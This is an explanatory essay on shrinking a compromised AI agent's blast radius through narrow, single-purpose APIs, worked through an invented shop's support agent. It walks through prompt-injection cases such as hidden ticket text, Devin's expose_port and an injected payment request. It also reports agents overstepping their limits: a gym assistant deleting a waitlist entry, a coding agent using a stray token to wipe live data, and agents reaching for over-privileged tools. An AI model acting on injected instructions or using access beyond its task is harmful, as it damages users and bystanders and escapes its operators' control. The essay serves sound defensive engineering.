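# Limiting the damage a compromised AI agent can do by making its APIs small and single-purpose

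## Why the design of an API decides how much harm an agent can do

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and makes a series of calls to other software to finish a task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern as calling tools in a loop. A user states the task in ordinary language, the model picks an operation, and software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next operation. Agents use this loop to search mailboxes, edit files and move money. When an agent goes wrong, the damage depends on which operations the surrounding software accepts.

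A program's application programming interface, or API, is the set of operations that it accepts from other programs. Each operation is called an endpoint. A payment service might have one endpoint that refunds a card and another that lists past payments. A tool is a named operation that developers offer to the agent, with a description and a list of arguments, which are the values the model has to fill in. It is usually a thin layer over one or more endpoints. The difference matters because a service identifies its caller by a credential, a secret that is often a long string called a token, and the credential may give access to endpoints that none of the agent's tools use.

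Take a shop, invented for illustration, with 40,000 customers. Its customer-support agent reads support tickets, looks up orders, gives refunds and replies by email, and it does all of this through three tools:

- `run_query(sql)` passes any statement in SQL, the standard language for reading and changing databases, to the shop's database.
- `issue_refund(account, amount)` pays the amount to the account.
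- `send_email(to, body)` sends any text to any address.

This set of tools is convenient to build and covers the whole job, but it also allows a lot that the job doesn't require, mostly because `run_query` is a general-purpose tool, one that accepts a program, query or command.

### One tool call, from the model to the server

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it in November 2024 as a replacement for the custom connection that each new data source had required. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls it the de facto standard. In July, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

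Suppose a customer writes to the shop that the kettle in order 5512 arrived cracked. The agent program has already sent the shop's MCP server a `tools/list` message. The reply contains each tool's name, its description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool takes. The program puts this list into the model's input, together with the shop's standing instructions and the customer's ticket. The model looks up the order with `run_query` and then produces a request:

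```json
{ "name": "issue_refund", "arguments": { "account": "C-20817", "amount": 24.00 } }
```

So far the model has only written text in an agreed form, and no money has moved. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that the model "never runs anything on its own". The agent program extracts the request from the model's output and sends it to the server as a `tools/call` message, along with the credential. The server checks the message and runs its own code, which calls the payment service's refund endpoint. The agent program then adds the result to the model's input, and the process repeats until the model answers without requesting another tool. The model receives only the schema and the result, not the tool's code.

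Ordinary software handles everything after the model's output, and developers can write it to reject calls. The tools section of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, *Tools* (2026), requires servers to validate all inputs, implement access controls and limit the rate of calls, and recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. Whoever builds the server decides what the access controls permit. NSA found that many implementations omit authentication, and that those which include it often fail to separate permission to read from permission to create, change or delete. Users of the MCP server for GitHub, a code-hosting site, granted blanket access, so the tools could read private repositories and write to public ones.

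A server can follow the specification and still offer a tool that does far too much. One of the specification's examples is `execute_sql`, which takes a SQL query as an argument, like the shop's `run_query`.

### Three ways an agent goes wrong

In a prompt injection, an outsider puts text in material the agent reads, and that text makes the agent follow the outsider's instructions. The support agent reads outsiders' text all day, and a ticket about a late parcel might end with an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to email the customer list to some address. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to how language models work. A database engine can keep commands separate from the data they handle, but a language model receives the shop's instructions and the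 customer's ticket as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C thinks developers may never fully fix this and should work on reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks.

One of the eleven real attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues collect shows how a tool that accepts more than it needs to can add to the harm an agent does. The coding agent Devin visited a web page that contained an attacker's instructions. It started a web server over its entire file system, then used `expose_port`, a tool meant for testing, to open that server to the public internet. The tool accepted any port (a numbered channel through which a computer takes connections). Christodorescu and colleagues suggest limiting the tool to a predefined range of safe ports that nobody can change from inside the agent's environment.

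Agents also make mistakes when no attacker is involved. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent can misread an ambiguous request and disclose information it should have withheld. The law firm Mallesons mentions developers who lost code because of an agent's poor judgement. In the shop, an agent that misplaced the decimal point would refund 2,400 instead of 24.00.

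An agent can also do harm by overstepping its task. In August 2026 ABC News reported on an AI assistant that had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list. According to Australia's signals-intelligence agency, ASD (2026), the user had not explicitly approved the removal and the agent could not reverse it. Nobody had tricked the agent, and it got its user the booking, but the booking system evidently accepted the calls it made along the way.

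An agent is compromised when an attack or error makes its next calls serve someone other than its user, or no one. The gym assistant doesn't quite fit this definition, since it served its user at a stranger's expense, but the same kind of limit would have stopped it.

Suppose the shop wants no refund above 100 dollars. It can write the rule into the agent's standing instructions, or it can make the refund endpoint reject any larger amount. The instruction is only text in the model's input, so the agent can still break it. A ticket may contain injected text that contradicts the rule, the agent may misplace a decimal point, or it may make an exception to get a ticket closed. The endpoint rejects a refund above the limit whatever led to the request.

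Training a model to respect the rule helps, but Christodorescu and colleagues describe the resulting guarantee as statistical, meaning it holds with a probability that varies with the input. In their example, a safeguard that correctly refuses 99 times in 100 still lets one attempt in 100 through. That figure is illustrative, not measured, and better models may well improve on it, but an attacker who can file tickets freely can still try as many times as he likes.

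David C advises developers to estimate the impact of an injection by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools and APIs. A compromised agent's blast radius is the most harm it could do before something outside the model stops it. Government advice is similar. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released guidance on agents jointly with five partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. According to ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*, the agencies warn that whoever takes over an agent inherits its "excessive privileges".

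A limit in the API also has weaknesses. It works only if it covers every way the agent can move money, and it still allows a 90-dollar refund to the wrong person. Developers also have to set it before they know the task. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs write access to one comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different access, and no developer has listed the permissions for either request. Christodorescu and colleagues treat this as an open research problem. Setting permissions is easier for the shop, because a support agent does the same few things every day and someone can list them.

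### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

The ideas of narrow authority and of checking each use of it are much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder set out both in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975, when many people commonly shared one large computer. The paper's first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, lists eight design principles. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder meant it mainly to limit the damage from "an accident or error", which includes mistakes such as a misplaced decimal point.

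Their airline example applies to the shop almost unchanged. A human reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list for the flights he is responsible for. The airline might withhold the list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. The shop's support agent, by contrast, needs only the orders of the customer who wrote in, but can use `run_query` to fetch the records of all 40,000 customers.

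Complete mediation is the principle that a system must check every access to every object for authority. Zhang and colleagues stress that this applies to every attempt, not just the first. Servers using the current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have little choice but to check each request, because the protocol no longer has sessions and each request is sent independently. If a server issues an identifier for a shopping basket, for example, the MCP specification advises treating it as "a name, not a capability" and checking the caller's authority over that basket on every call.

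A third principle on the 1975 list, fail-safe defaults, bears on how to narrow `run_query`. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to grant access by explicit permission instead of listing what to exclude. A mistake in a list of permissions makes the system refuse a legitimate request, and a user soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of exclusions lets a bad request through, perhaps for years, without anyone noticing. By this principle, a tool that can only fetch an order is a better way to narrow `run_query` than a filter that blocks SQL statements containing `DELETE`, because the filter is a list of exclusions. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "protected subsystem" for a closed-off body of data and procedures that other programs can reach only at designated entry points, and a narrow API does the same job across a network.

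Even under least privilege, an outsider can sometimes use the authority that a program needs for its work. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells what he calls a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in a directory called SYSX, so the staff had given it permission to write files there. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

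Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler cannot refuse all output to SYSX, because some users may be entitled to write there, and a built-in list of sensitive files would need updating whenever a new one appeared. He attributes the problem to the compiler using both its own authority and the user's, with no way to indicate which it was using for which file. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies an object and proves the holder's right to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file could not direct output there.

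The support agent is in the same position as the compiler, because it has the shop's authority over refunds but acts on requests from customers who have none. Developers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C thinks they cannot repair a language model, which he calls an "inherently confusable" deputy. The agent is also more dangerous than Hardy's compiler, because it can choose the wrong operation altogether, while the compiler could only write its output to the wrong place.

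Complete mediation therefore has to check whether the customer who wrote the ticket is owed the refund. If the refund endpoint checks only whether the support agent may refund account C-20817, the same check would pass for every account in the shop, so running it on every call doesn't limit which accounts a compromised agent can refund.

### Three meanings of "atomic"

Developers often call a small, well-made operation "atomic", but the word has three meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean that an operation is a single low-level step, such as reading or writing one record. A tool that does this is a primitive tool, and its designers expect the agent to combine it with others. "Atomic" can also mean that a tool is single-purpose, so it serves one purpose and can do nothing else. In database work, it means that an operation either completes fully or changes nothing. Some possible operations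 in the shop are atomic in one sense but far from atomic in another.

| Operation in the shop | One low-level operation | One purpose | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write any value to any one database record | Yes | No | Yes |
| Delete all customers and their orders in one database transaction | No | No | Yes |
| Refund one order: check it, pay, mark it as refunded, or undo everything | No | Yes | Yes |
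| The same refund, but a crash after payment leaves the order unmarked | No | Yes | No |

Giving an operation a single purpose limits the damage more than making it small or all-or-nothing. Writing one record is a very small operation, but an agent that may write any record can change every price, address and balance in the shop, one call at a time. Refunding an order takes several low-level steps, but if the server keeps them together, the agent can use them only to refund an order. Making an operation all-or-nothing protects against half-finished work, such as a payment that leaves the order open to a second refund, but not against completed work that nobody wanted, such as an atomic transaction that deletes all 40,000 customers.

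## Working out the worst case before changing anything

Before redesigning its three tools, the shop can estimate how much a compromised agent could cost it with the current ones. The estimate shows which tool to fix first, and the shop can repeat it after each change to see how much the change helped.

Working out the worst case starts with a list of every operation the agent's credentials allow, including those no tool uses, such as the payment service's endpoint for listing past payments. If someone has stored the payment service's credential in a database table that `run_query` can read, a compromised agent can email that credential to an attacker, who can then call the endpoint directly.

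The list also goes out of date. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources on how agents get permission to act, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email, files or payments. This can happen without any change to the agent's code if the server adds a new tool. Surapani and colleagues want a new tool or a changed schema to require fresh approval. Their possible attackers also include a tool provider who misrepresents what a tool does in its name or description. The shop should therefore build its list from the permissions each service has granted, not from the descriptions the model reads.

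For each operation on the list, the shop writes down four numbers:

- *c* is the number of calls the agent could make before something outside the model stops it.
- *k* is the number of objects, such as accounts or records, that one call can touch.
- *v* is the loss from harm to one object.
- *r* is the share of that loss that the shop could not recover, from 0 to 1.

The worst case for one operation is c × k × v × r, and the worst case for the agent is the sum over all its operations. Where an operation acts on things that already exist, c × k is capped at the number of those things. For example, if 600 calls could each read 40,000 customer records, c × k would be 24 million, but the shop has only 40,000 customers.

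This arithmetic leaves out how likely an attack is. A probability would turn the worst case into an expected loss, which is useful for deciding how much to spend on security. But the shop has no good way to estimate that probability, and it would change whenever an attacker found a better injection. The number of records one call can return, by contrast, depends only on the shop's own software.

### The shop's starting figures

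Suppose the agent can make ten calls a minute and staff would notice something wrong within an hour, which gives 600 calls. The payment service rejects any single refund above 5,000 euros, and the shop assumes it would recover none of the money paid to an attacker. Refunds alone could then cost 600 × 1 × 5,000 × 1, or 3,000,000 euros.

The other losses are harder to estimate. The shop guesses that a leaked customer record would cost it 10 euros in notices and complaints, re-creating a deleted record would cost 20 euros, and a fraudulent email sent from the shop's real address would cost 50 euros. A nightly backup would restore all but 5 percent of deleted records.

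| Operation | Calls (c) | Objects per call (k) | Objects after the cap | Loss per object (v) | Share lost for good (r) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund an account | 600 | 1 | 600 | €5,000 | 1 | €3,000,000 |
| Read customer records | 600 | 40,000 | 40,000 | €10 | 1 | €400,000 |
| Delete customer records | 600 | 40,000 | 40,000 | €20 | 0.05 | €40,000 |
| Send an email | 600 | 1 | 600 | €50 | 1 | €30,000 |

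The total of 3,470,000 euros is slightly too high, because the four operations share the same 600 calls. An agent that read all the records with one call, deleted them with another and used the remaining 598 for refunds would cost the shop 3,430,000 euros. For this purpose, overstating the loss is safer than understating it.

The table is also incomplete because of `run_query`. SQL can change prices, redirect deliveries or lock staff out of their accounts, and each of these deserves a row. A single-purpose tool needs only one row, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose tool might do, so the shop can only list what the database credential permits and estimate the cost of the worst items.

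Refunds have no cap because `issue_refund` is not tied to an order. Every call creates a new payment, so a compromised agent could refund the same account 600 times unless the shop's payment account ran out first. The figure also depends heavily on how soon someone checks the refunds. If nobody looked for ten hours overnight instead of one, the agent could make 6,000 calls and the refund row would come to 30 million euros, or the account's balance if that were lower.

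### What each change would lower

Each change the shop might make lowers a number in the table, removes rows, or does both. Replacing `run_query` with a tool that fetches one order lowers k from 40,000 to 1 and removes the row for deletion. Taking the refund amount from the order, instead of letting the model choose it, lowers v, since a refund for a 24-euro kettle can then be only 24 euros. A credential that permits fewer operations removes rows, including rows for endpoints that no tool uses. A budget, which is a server-enforced limit on how often or how much the agent may use a tool, lowers c. Holding each refund for a day, so that staff can cancel it, lowers r.

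Because the numbers are multiplied together, modest limits can greatly reduce the worst case. Capping each refund at 100 euros would reduce the refund row from 3,000,000 euros to 60,000, and allowing only 60 refunds an hour would reduce it further to 6,000. Reading customer records would then be the row with the largest loss by far, so the shop should address `run_query` next.

The order of the changes can matter too. A call budget on `run_query` would do almost nothing now, because a single call can return all 40,000 records. Once each call returns only one customer's record, 600 calls expose 600 customers, and each further cut in calls protects more customers.

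The sum leaves out harm that permitted calls do in combination. Customer records that `run_query` returns stay within the shop's systems until a tool such as `send_email` sends them outside. The table accounts for this pair by counting the full cost of a leak against reading the records, but the shop will not foresee every such pair. An average loss per record can also mislead. Ten euros may be about right for a leak of 40,000 records, but a customer hiding from a violent former partner could suffer far more if their address alone leaked.

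*An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) measures exposure another way, by counting the methods, channels and data items through which an attacker can interact with a program, and weighting each by the damage it could do relative to the effort of reaching it. This suits comparing similar programs, such as two mail servers, but it doesn't express damage in money, and effort matters little once an attacker controls an agent that already has access. Surapani and colleagues discuss scoring the risk of each call just before it runs, based on the kind of action, the sensitivity of the object and whether untrusted text influenced the request. Such a score can determine which calls need a person's approval, but they insist that it must not replace fixed rules, such as a ban on sending personal data outside the company.

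### OWASP's three causes of excessive agency

Security specialists call the problem measured in the table "excessive agency". The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, includes it in a ranked list of security risks for applications built on large language models. The entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever made the model go wrong. It gives three root causes, and the shop has all of them.

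Excessive functionality means a tool can do things the job does not need. OWASP's examples include a document reader that can also modify and delete documents, and a tool that developers tried out, replaced and never removed. In the shop, `run_query` can delete customer records, though answering tickets only requires looking them up.

Excessive permissions are a fault in the account or credential behind the tool. In one OWASP example, a tool for reading data connects to the database with an account that can also insert, update and delete. In another, a tool that should open one user's files connects through a privileged account with access to everyone's. The shop would still have this problem if it replaced `run_query` with a tool that only looked up orders but kept the old database credential. A bug in the new tool's code could then still expose every table.

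An agent has excessive autonomy when it can take high-impact actions without independent verification and approval. The support agent, for example, can refund 5,000 euros without anyone's approval.

Each cause has its own fix, as OWASP shows with an assistant that summarises a user's email. The developer chose a plugin that can also send messages, and a malicious email tricks the assistant into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. A plugin that can only read mail would prevent this, as would a read-only credential for the mail service or a rule that the user must press "send" on every message. OWASP classes limits on the sending rate separately because they reduce the damage and give people more time to notice the attack, but do not prevent it. In the shop's table, such a limit lowers only c.

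Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the August 2026 edition of OWASP's list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. This time, according to the security company ReversingLabs, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm done by AI. Automatic classifiers found 6,639 detailed enough to sort. The practitioners' vote made up three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents one-quarter, because the project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override the vote.

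The two kinds of evidence seem to agree fairly well on excessive agency. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity supports the project, said in OWASP's announcement (2026) that the two kinds agree most clearly on this risk. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) makes the same point, but also describes sensitive information disclosure as the only entry where the two fully agree.

Practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation, which Infosecurity Magazine quotes, is that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners had simply overrated the risk. Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record. Invicti attributes this partly to wrong answers that now set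 off wrong actions in other software. The shop therefore has reason to count mistakes as well as attacks. The worst-case sum already includes both, since a refund costs the same whatever caused it.

None of this measures the size of the losses. Votes decide most of the ranking, and the shop can't learn from a count of incidents whether a typical one costs 50 euros or 3 million. The list is a reason to look for excessive agency early, but the shop still has to work out its own possible losses.

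Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that makes login software, told ReversingLabs that confining a fooled agent to one record has "turned a breach into a log entry". Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, thinks the emphasis on limits is mistaken. He told ReversingLabs that an agent needs enough agency to find and repair its own security gaps, and that restricting it makes it less capable and less secure. He also argued that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it afresh on each run. His second argument is a good one against trying to predict what an agent will do, but the worst-case sum does not depend on such a prediction, because it counts what the servers would accept. His first argument has more force for an agent that maintains software than for one that answers tickets, because the support agent does not need to read 40,000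 records to repair anything.

### Five levels at which to look for excess

OWASP's causes explain why a row is in the table. To find what is excessive in a particular tool, the shop can check it at each of the five levels at which Surapani and colleagues think developers should define least privilege.

| Level | What to check | The shop at present |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Which tools the agent can see | Three, including one that runs any SQL |
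| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | No check, so a question about opening hours can end in a refund |
| Argument | Which object, recipient, query or amount the call names | Any account, any address, any query, up to €5,000 |
| Data | How much of the result goes back to the model | Every column of every matching record |
| Delegation | Whether a second agent gets more authority than its part of the task needs | No second agent |

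Many developers start by shortening the agent's list of tools, since hiding a tool is easy. Surapani and colleagues warn that this leaves each remaining tool as powerful as before. If the shop removed `send_email`, the agent could still refund any account. Removing a tool deletes its rows from the table only if the credential behind the tool is also removed.

Ordinary job roles are too coarse at the invocation level. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a "support assistant" role, whose permissions should vary with the customer, the state of the ticket and the sensitivity of the data.

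Checks on arguments and on returned data reduce k and v the most. An order lookup that returns the customer's full payment history exposes far more data than one that returns the items, the price and the delivery date, even if both tools accept only an order number.

Delegation matters once an agent can start other agents, called sub-agents, and give them parts of its task. Surapani and colleagues describe a failure in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a sub-agent that handles finance, but leaves out the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. If the shop later hands refunds to a separate agent, the shop should add that agent's operations to the support agent's table, because the support agent can reach them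 by asking the refund agent.

### Testing the limits by trying to exceed them

A table based on documentation records which calls the shop believes its servers will reject. Someone has to test this by sending the servers calls they should reject.

The tester should send these calls directly to the endpoints, using a credential with the same permissions as the agent's, on a copy of the system with invented customers and no real money. If the tester instead asks the agent to misbehave and the model refuses, the test doesn't show what the API would have allowed. Surapani and colleagues also point out that a call can bypass a check placed next to the model by reaching the tool another way, which a test run only through the agent would miss.

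At the start, the shop might try these calls:

- a refund of 5,001 euros, which the payment service should reject;
- a refund to a customer who has not written in;
- a query that deletes one invented customer;
- a query on the table of staff salaries;
- a request to the endpoint that lists past payments.

Only the 5,001-euro refund would fail today. After the redesign, all five should fail. The tester should check the database and the payment records as well as the reply, because a server can return an error after making the change.

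The number of calls and the share lost for good need separate tests. To check the estimate of 600 calls, the shop can run a burst of small refunds between test accounts, without warning the staff on duty, and time how long they take to stop it. If they need three hours, c is 1,800 and the refund row triples to 9 million euros. To check the 5 percent, the shop can delete the copied customer table and restore it from last night's backup. If the restore fails, r rises to 1 and the deletion row goes from 40,000 to 800,000 euros.

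The tests should also include legitimate calls, because a refund endpoint that rejected everything would pass every test in the list above. Surapani and colleagues want developers to judge any least-privilege mechanism by the legitimate requests it refuses, the delays it adds and the burden it places on users, as well as by the attacks it prevents.

Comparing the permissions the agent holds with those it uses will turn up excess permissions that nobody thought to test. Suppose the shop goes through three months of logs and finds that the agent used `run_query` only to read orders and customer records, never looked up more than one customer for a ticket, and made no refund above 310 euros. The agent never used its permissions to delete data, read other tables, or make refunds between 310 and 5,000 euros. The same comparison would also catch the abandoned plugin in OWASP's example. The logs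 have to include arguments and the size of results, because nobody can tell from a count of 9,000 `run_query` calls how narrow those calls were.

The shop may be able to remove a permission the agent hasn't used, but it should first ask why the agent has it. Three months of logs from the spring would miss the returns that follow Christmas, and a recall of faulty kettles might happen once in five years. The shop can give rare jobs like these to a person. The logs can also show the agent using permissions it never needed, because it was compromised or mistaken, so the shop should check the largest refunds and the widest queries against the tickets that led to them before treating them as normal.

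## Deciding what one tool should do

Developers can offer an agent the same function in several ways, and a compromised agent can do far more harm with some of them than with others. The support agent needs to refund the customer whose kettle arrived cracked, for example, and the shop could provide for that with any of these four designs:

| Design | Tools | What a compromised agent could do |
|---|---|---|
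| General-purpose tool | `call_api(method, path, body)` | Send any request that the order and payment services accept from its credential: read every order, delete orders, pay any account |
| One tool with an "action" argument | `manage_order(action, order_id, details)`, with the actions `get`, `refund`, `change_address` and `delete` | Take any of the four actions on any order, such as redirecting a stranger's parcel |
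| Primitive tools | `read_order(order_id)`, `create_payment(account, amount)`, `set_order_status(order_id, status)` | Pay any account without an order, pay for one order many times, or mark orders as refunded without paying |
| Task-level tool | `refund_order(order_id, amount)` | Refund the wrong orders or too much money, but only once per order and only to whoever paid |

`call_api` has the same fault as `run_query` because only the credential limits what it can do. `manage_order` lets the model choose from a fixed set of actions through the `action` argument. With the primitive tools, the shop relies on the agent to read the order, pay the customer and mark the order as refunded, in that sequence. `refund_order` is a task-level tool, which does the whole task in one call and keeps the steps inside the server. The server's code checks that the customer paid for the order and hasn't already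 been refunded, returns the money to the card used for payment, marks the order as refunded and reports the result.

### Smaller operations can add up to more authority

Together, the primitive tools permit more than `refund_order` does, and they take three calls to issue a refund instead of one. A developer looking for "atomic" tools might well choose them anyway, because each does so little.

An agent can combine its tools freely, so its authority covers every outcome that some sequence of calls could produce. If a shop splits its `refund_order` tool into three, the agent can still make a proper refund by calling them in order, but it can now also pay without looking at an order, pay twice, or pay one account and mark another customer's order as refunded. Each call looks legitimate by itself, so a server that checks calls one at a time would not catch the misuse. The shop could make `create_payment`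 fail unless a matching `read_order` came first, but it would then be rebuilding `refund_order` in pieces.

Splitting `manage_order` is different because its four actions are alternatives, not steps in one procedure. If each action has its own tool, the shop can give the agent lookups and refunds but withhold deletion. The split reduces the agent's authority only if the shop withholds at least one tool, since an agent with all four can do everything `manage_order` allowed.

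Giving each tool fewer operations doesn't by itself reduce an agent's authority. As a rough guide, developers should put alternative operations in separate tools, so that they can withhold some from the agent, and keep the steps of a procedure together in one tool.

### Replacing three calendar tools with one

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* advised developers against simply wrapping each API endpoint in a tool. Instead of `list_users`, `list_events` and `create_event`, it suggested a single `schedule_event` tool that finds a time when people are free and books the meeting. Anthropic reasoned that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and makes fewer mistakes with tools that match whole tasks. The change can also serve as a security measure, though Anthropic did not present it as one.

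With the three old tools, a compromised agent can list every employee, read their calendars and book events. If it has only `schedule_event`, and that tool returns only the time it booked, the agent can still fill people's days with bogus meetings and work out roughly when they are free. But it never receives the staff list or the titles of people's existing events, such as medical appointments.

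Combining calls into one tool limits the agent only if the old tools are removed. AWS's *AGENTPERF06-BP03 Optimize meta-tool utilization and tool chaining*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, similarly recommends combining predictable sequences of calls. But it tells developers to keep the individual tools as well, so that the agent can fall back on them for unfamiliar tasks. This suits AWS's aims of saving time and tokens (the units of text that models process), but it takes no authority away from the agent.

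Agents also use broad tools when they don't need to, even without an attacker. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task and six tools. Any of the six could complete the task, but three carried more privilege than it required. The simulation sometimes made the narrower tools fail with temporary faults such as connection errors. The study measured how often an agent used a broader tool within five turns while a narrower one remained untried. Six models did so in more than 30 percent of scenarios, and the small open model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9 percent. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent.

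GPT-5.2 switched to broader tools more often after narrower ones failed. It chose a broader tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one narrower tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A calendar agent might do the same if `schedule_event` timed out and `list_events` were still available.

Labelling the tools helps somewhat. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), eight models ran the same 544 scenarios with and without each tool's privilege stated in its description. The labels cut the choice of broader tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half, while irrelevant information in the same format did not help. On most models, though, the labels mainly led the agent to try the narrower tools before switching to a broader one. The shop could prevent that switch by withdrawing the broader tools, or by hiding any that a rare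 job needs until that job comes up. Surapani and colleagues describe AgenTRIM, a system that filters an agent's tools afresh at each step.

The agent must also lose access to the old endpoints. The code behind `schedule_event` still needs them to read calendars, but the agent should have no credential for them. *AI Agent Write Safety* (Law Zava, 2026) describes an April incident at PocketOS in which a coding agent found a token in an unrelated file. The token had been created for managing web domains, but it gave full authority over the company's hosting account. With one `volumeDelete` request, the agent wiped the live data and the backups stored with it. `volumeDelete` is about as single-purpose as an operation can be, but that didn't help because the agent could call it despite having no need for it.

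Replacing several calls with one can also increase an agent's authority. Block, the payments company, started with four calendar tools that mirrored Google's API and found, as Anthropic did, that agents had to chain too many of them to find a meeting time. Its second version copied the events into a database and gave the agent `query_database`, which runs any SQL query against them. An agent can now find a free hour or read every event in the database with a single call. Anthropic's `schedule_event` solves the same usability problem but, unlike `query_database`, leaves a compromised agent with less to read.

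### When to split a tool

Permissions and approvals often apply to a tool by name, so one tool should not combine two levels of risk. Block's agent, Goose, lets users set each tool to "Always Allow", "Allow Once" or "Denied". A user who chose "Always Allow" for `manage_order` after a few harmless lookups would also have approved deletions. Block therefore advises developers not to mix read and write operations in one tool unless the work requires it.

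GitHub has merged tools in its MCP server to make configuration leaner and performance faster, and some of these merges are harmless while others are risky. In one October release, GitHub (2025) replaced six tools for reading pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, with `pull_request_read`, whose `method` argument selects what to read. All six only read, so a user adds little risk by approving them together. The same release combined creating, updating and deleting labels in `label_write`. Two weeks later GitHub (2025) introduced `pull_request_review_write`, which can create, submit or delete a review.

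In *OSS granular PRs and issues toolsets*, mattdholloway (2026) objected in April that with the server's merged tools "you either get all of `issue_write` or none of it". He proposed 20 single-purpose tools, including one that can change an issue's title but not close the issue. These let users withhold individual operations, but they need the same `repo` scope as the old tools. A credential's scope determines which operations it allows and on which objects, so anyone who obtained the credential could still do everything `issue_write` did.

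Splitting a tool also adds code that can contain bugs. In the proposal's first version, the tools for submitting and deleting a draft review acted on the first draft they found, which might be someone else's. An automated review found the bug, and another developer fixed it by reusing the older tools' code.

The most common way to divide tools is to separate reading from writing. In its directory of connectors, the MCP servers that users can add to its model Claude, Anthropic doesn't allow a tool to accept both read and write web requests, even if the tool's description explains the difference. AWS (2026) recommends the split because it makes clear when an agent is doing something potentially destructive, lets developers set different permissions for reading and writing, and lowers the risk that an agent changes something by accident while gathering information. The split also makes it harder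 to widen an agent's authority without noticing. Microsoft (2026) describes teams that give an agent a broad "Reader" role, later want it to fix the problems it finds, and then grant it more access than it needs instead of rethinking the role.

A read can still do serious harm. Depending on a user's settings, Claude may run read-only tools without asking for confirmation each time, so nobody may review a read before it happens. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that approving an outgoing message does not undo the sensitive read that came before it. The shop should separate reads of customer records from harmless reads, such as looking up opening hours, rather than approve all reads automatically.

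Developers should separate writes they can undo from writes they can't, so that a person needs to approve only the second kind. Anthropic prefers separate tools for creating, updating and deleting, which is a good start, but the type of operation doesn't determine whether it can be undone. An update that overwrites the only record of a customer's address is irreversible, while a deletion that keeps the record in a bin for 30 days is easy to reverse. OpenAI's *Define tools* instead asks developers to mark a tool as destructive if its results would be irreversible or hard to reverse. Storyblok, which makes software for managing website content, applies a different approval rule to each of three tools: `execute_readonly` runs automatically, `execute_mutating` prompts the user for approval and `execute_destructive` requires confirmation.

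Actions that affect people outside the shop also need their own tools, because the shop can correct its own records but can't take back an email a customer has read. OpenAI's enterprise guide uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most serious outcome an agent can cause before someone or something else has to decide. If the shop has one tool for drafting replies and another for sending them, and a person approves each use of the second, the worst the agent can do with these tools without approval is write a bad draft. If a single tool did both, the shop would have to either require approval for every draft or let the agent send emails without approval.

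MCP lets developers attach hints to a tool that mark it as read-only, destructive or able to affect outside systems. These hints only help the agent program decide when to ask the user for confirmation. Salesforce's *General Best Practices* warns that some programs ignore them, and OpenAI stresses that they don't replace checks on the server. If a single-purpose tool has a wrong hint, the program may fail to ask for confirmation, but the tool still can't do anything beyond its purpose.

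### When to merge steps

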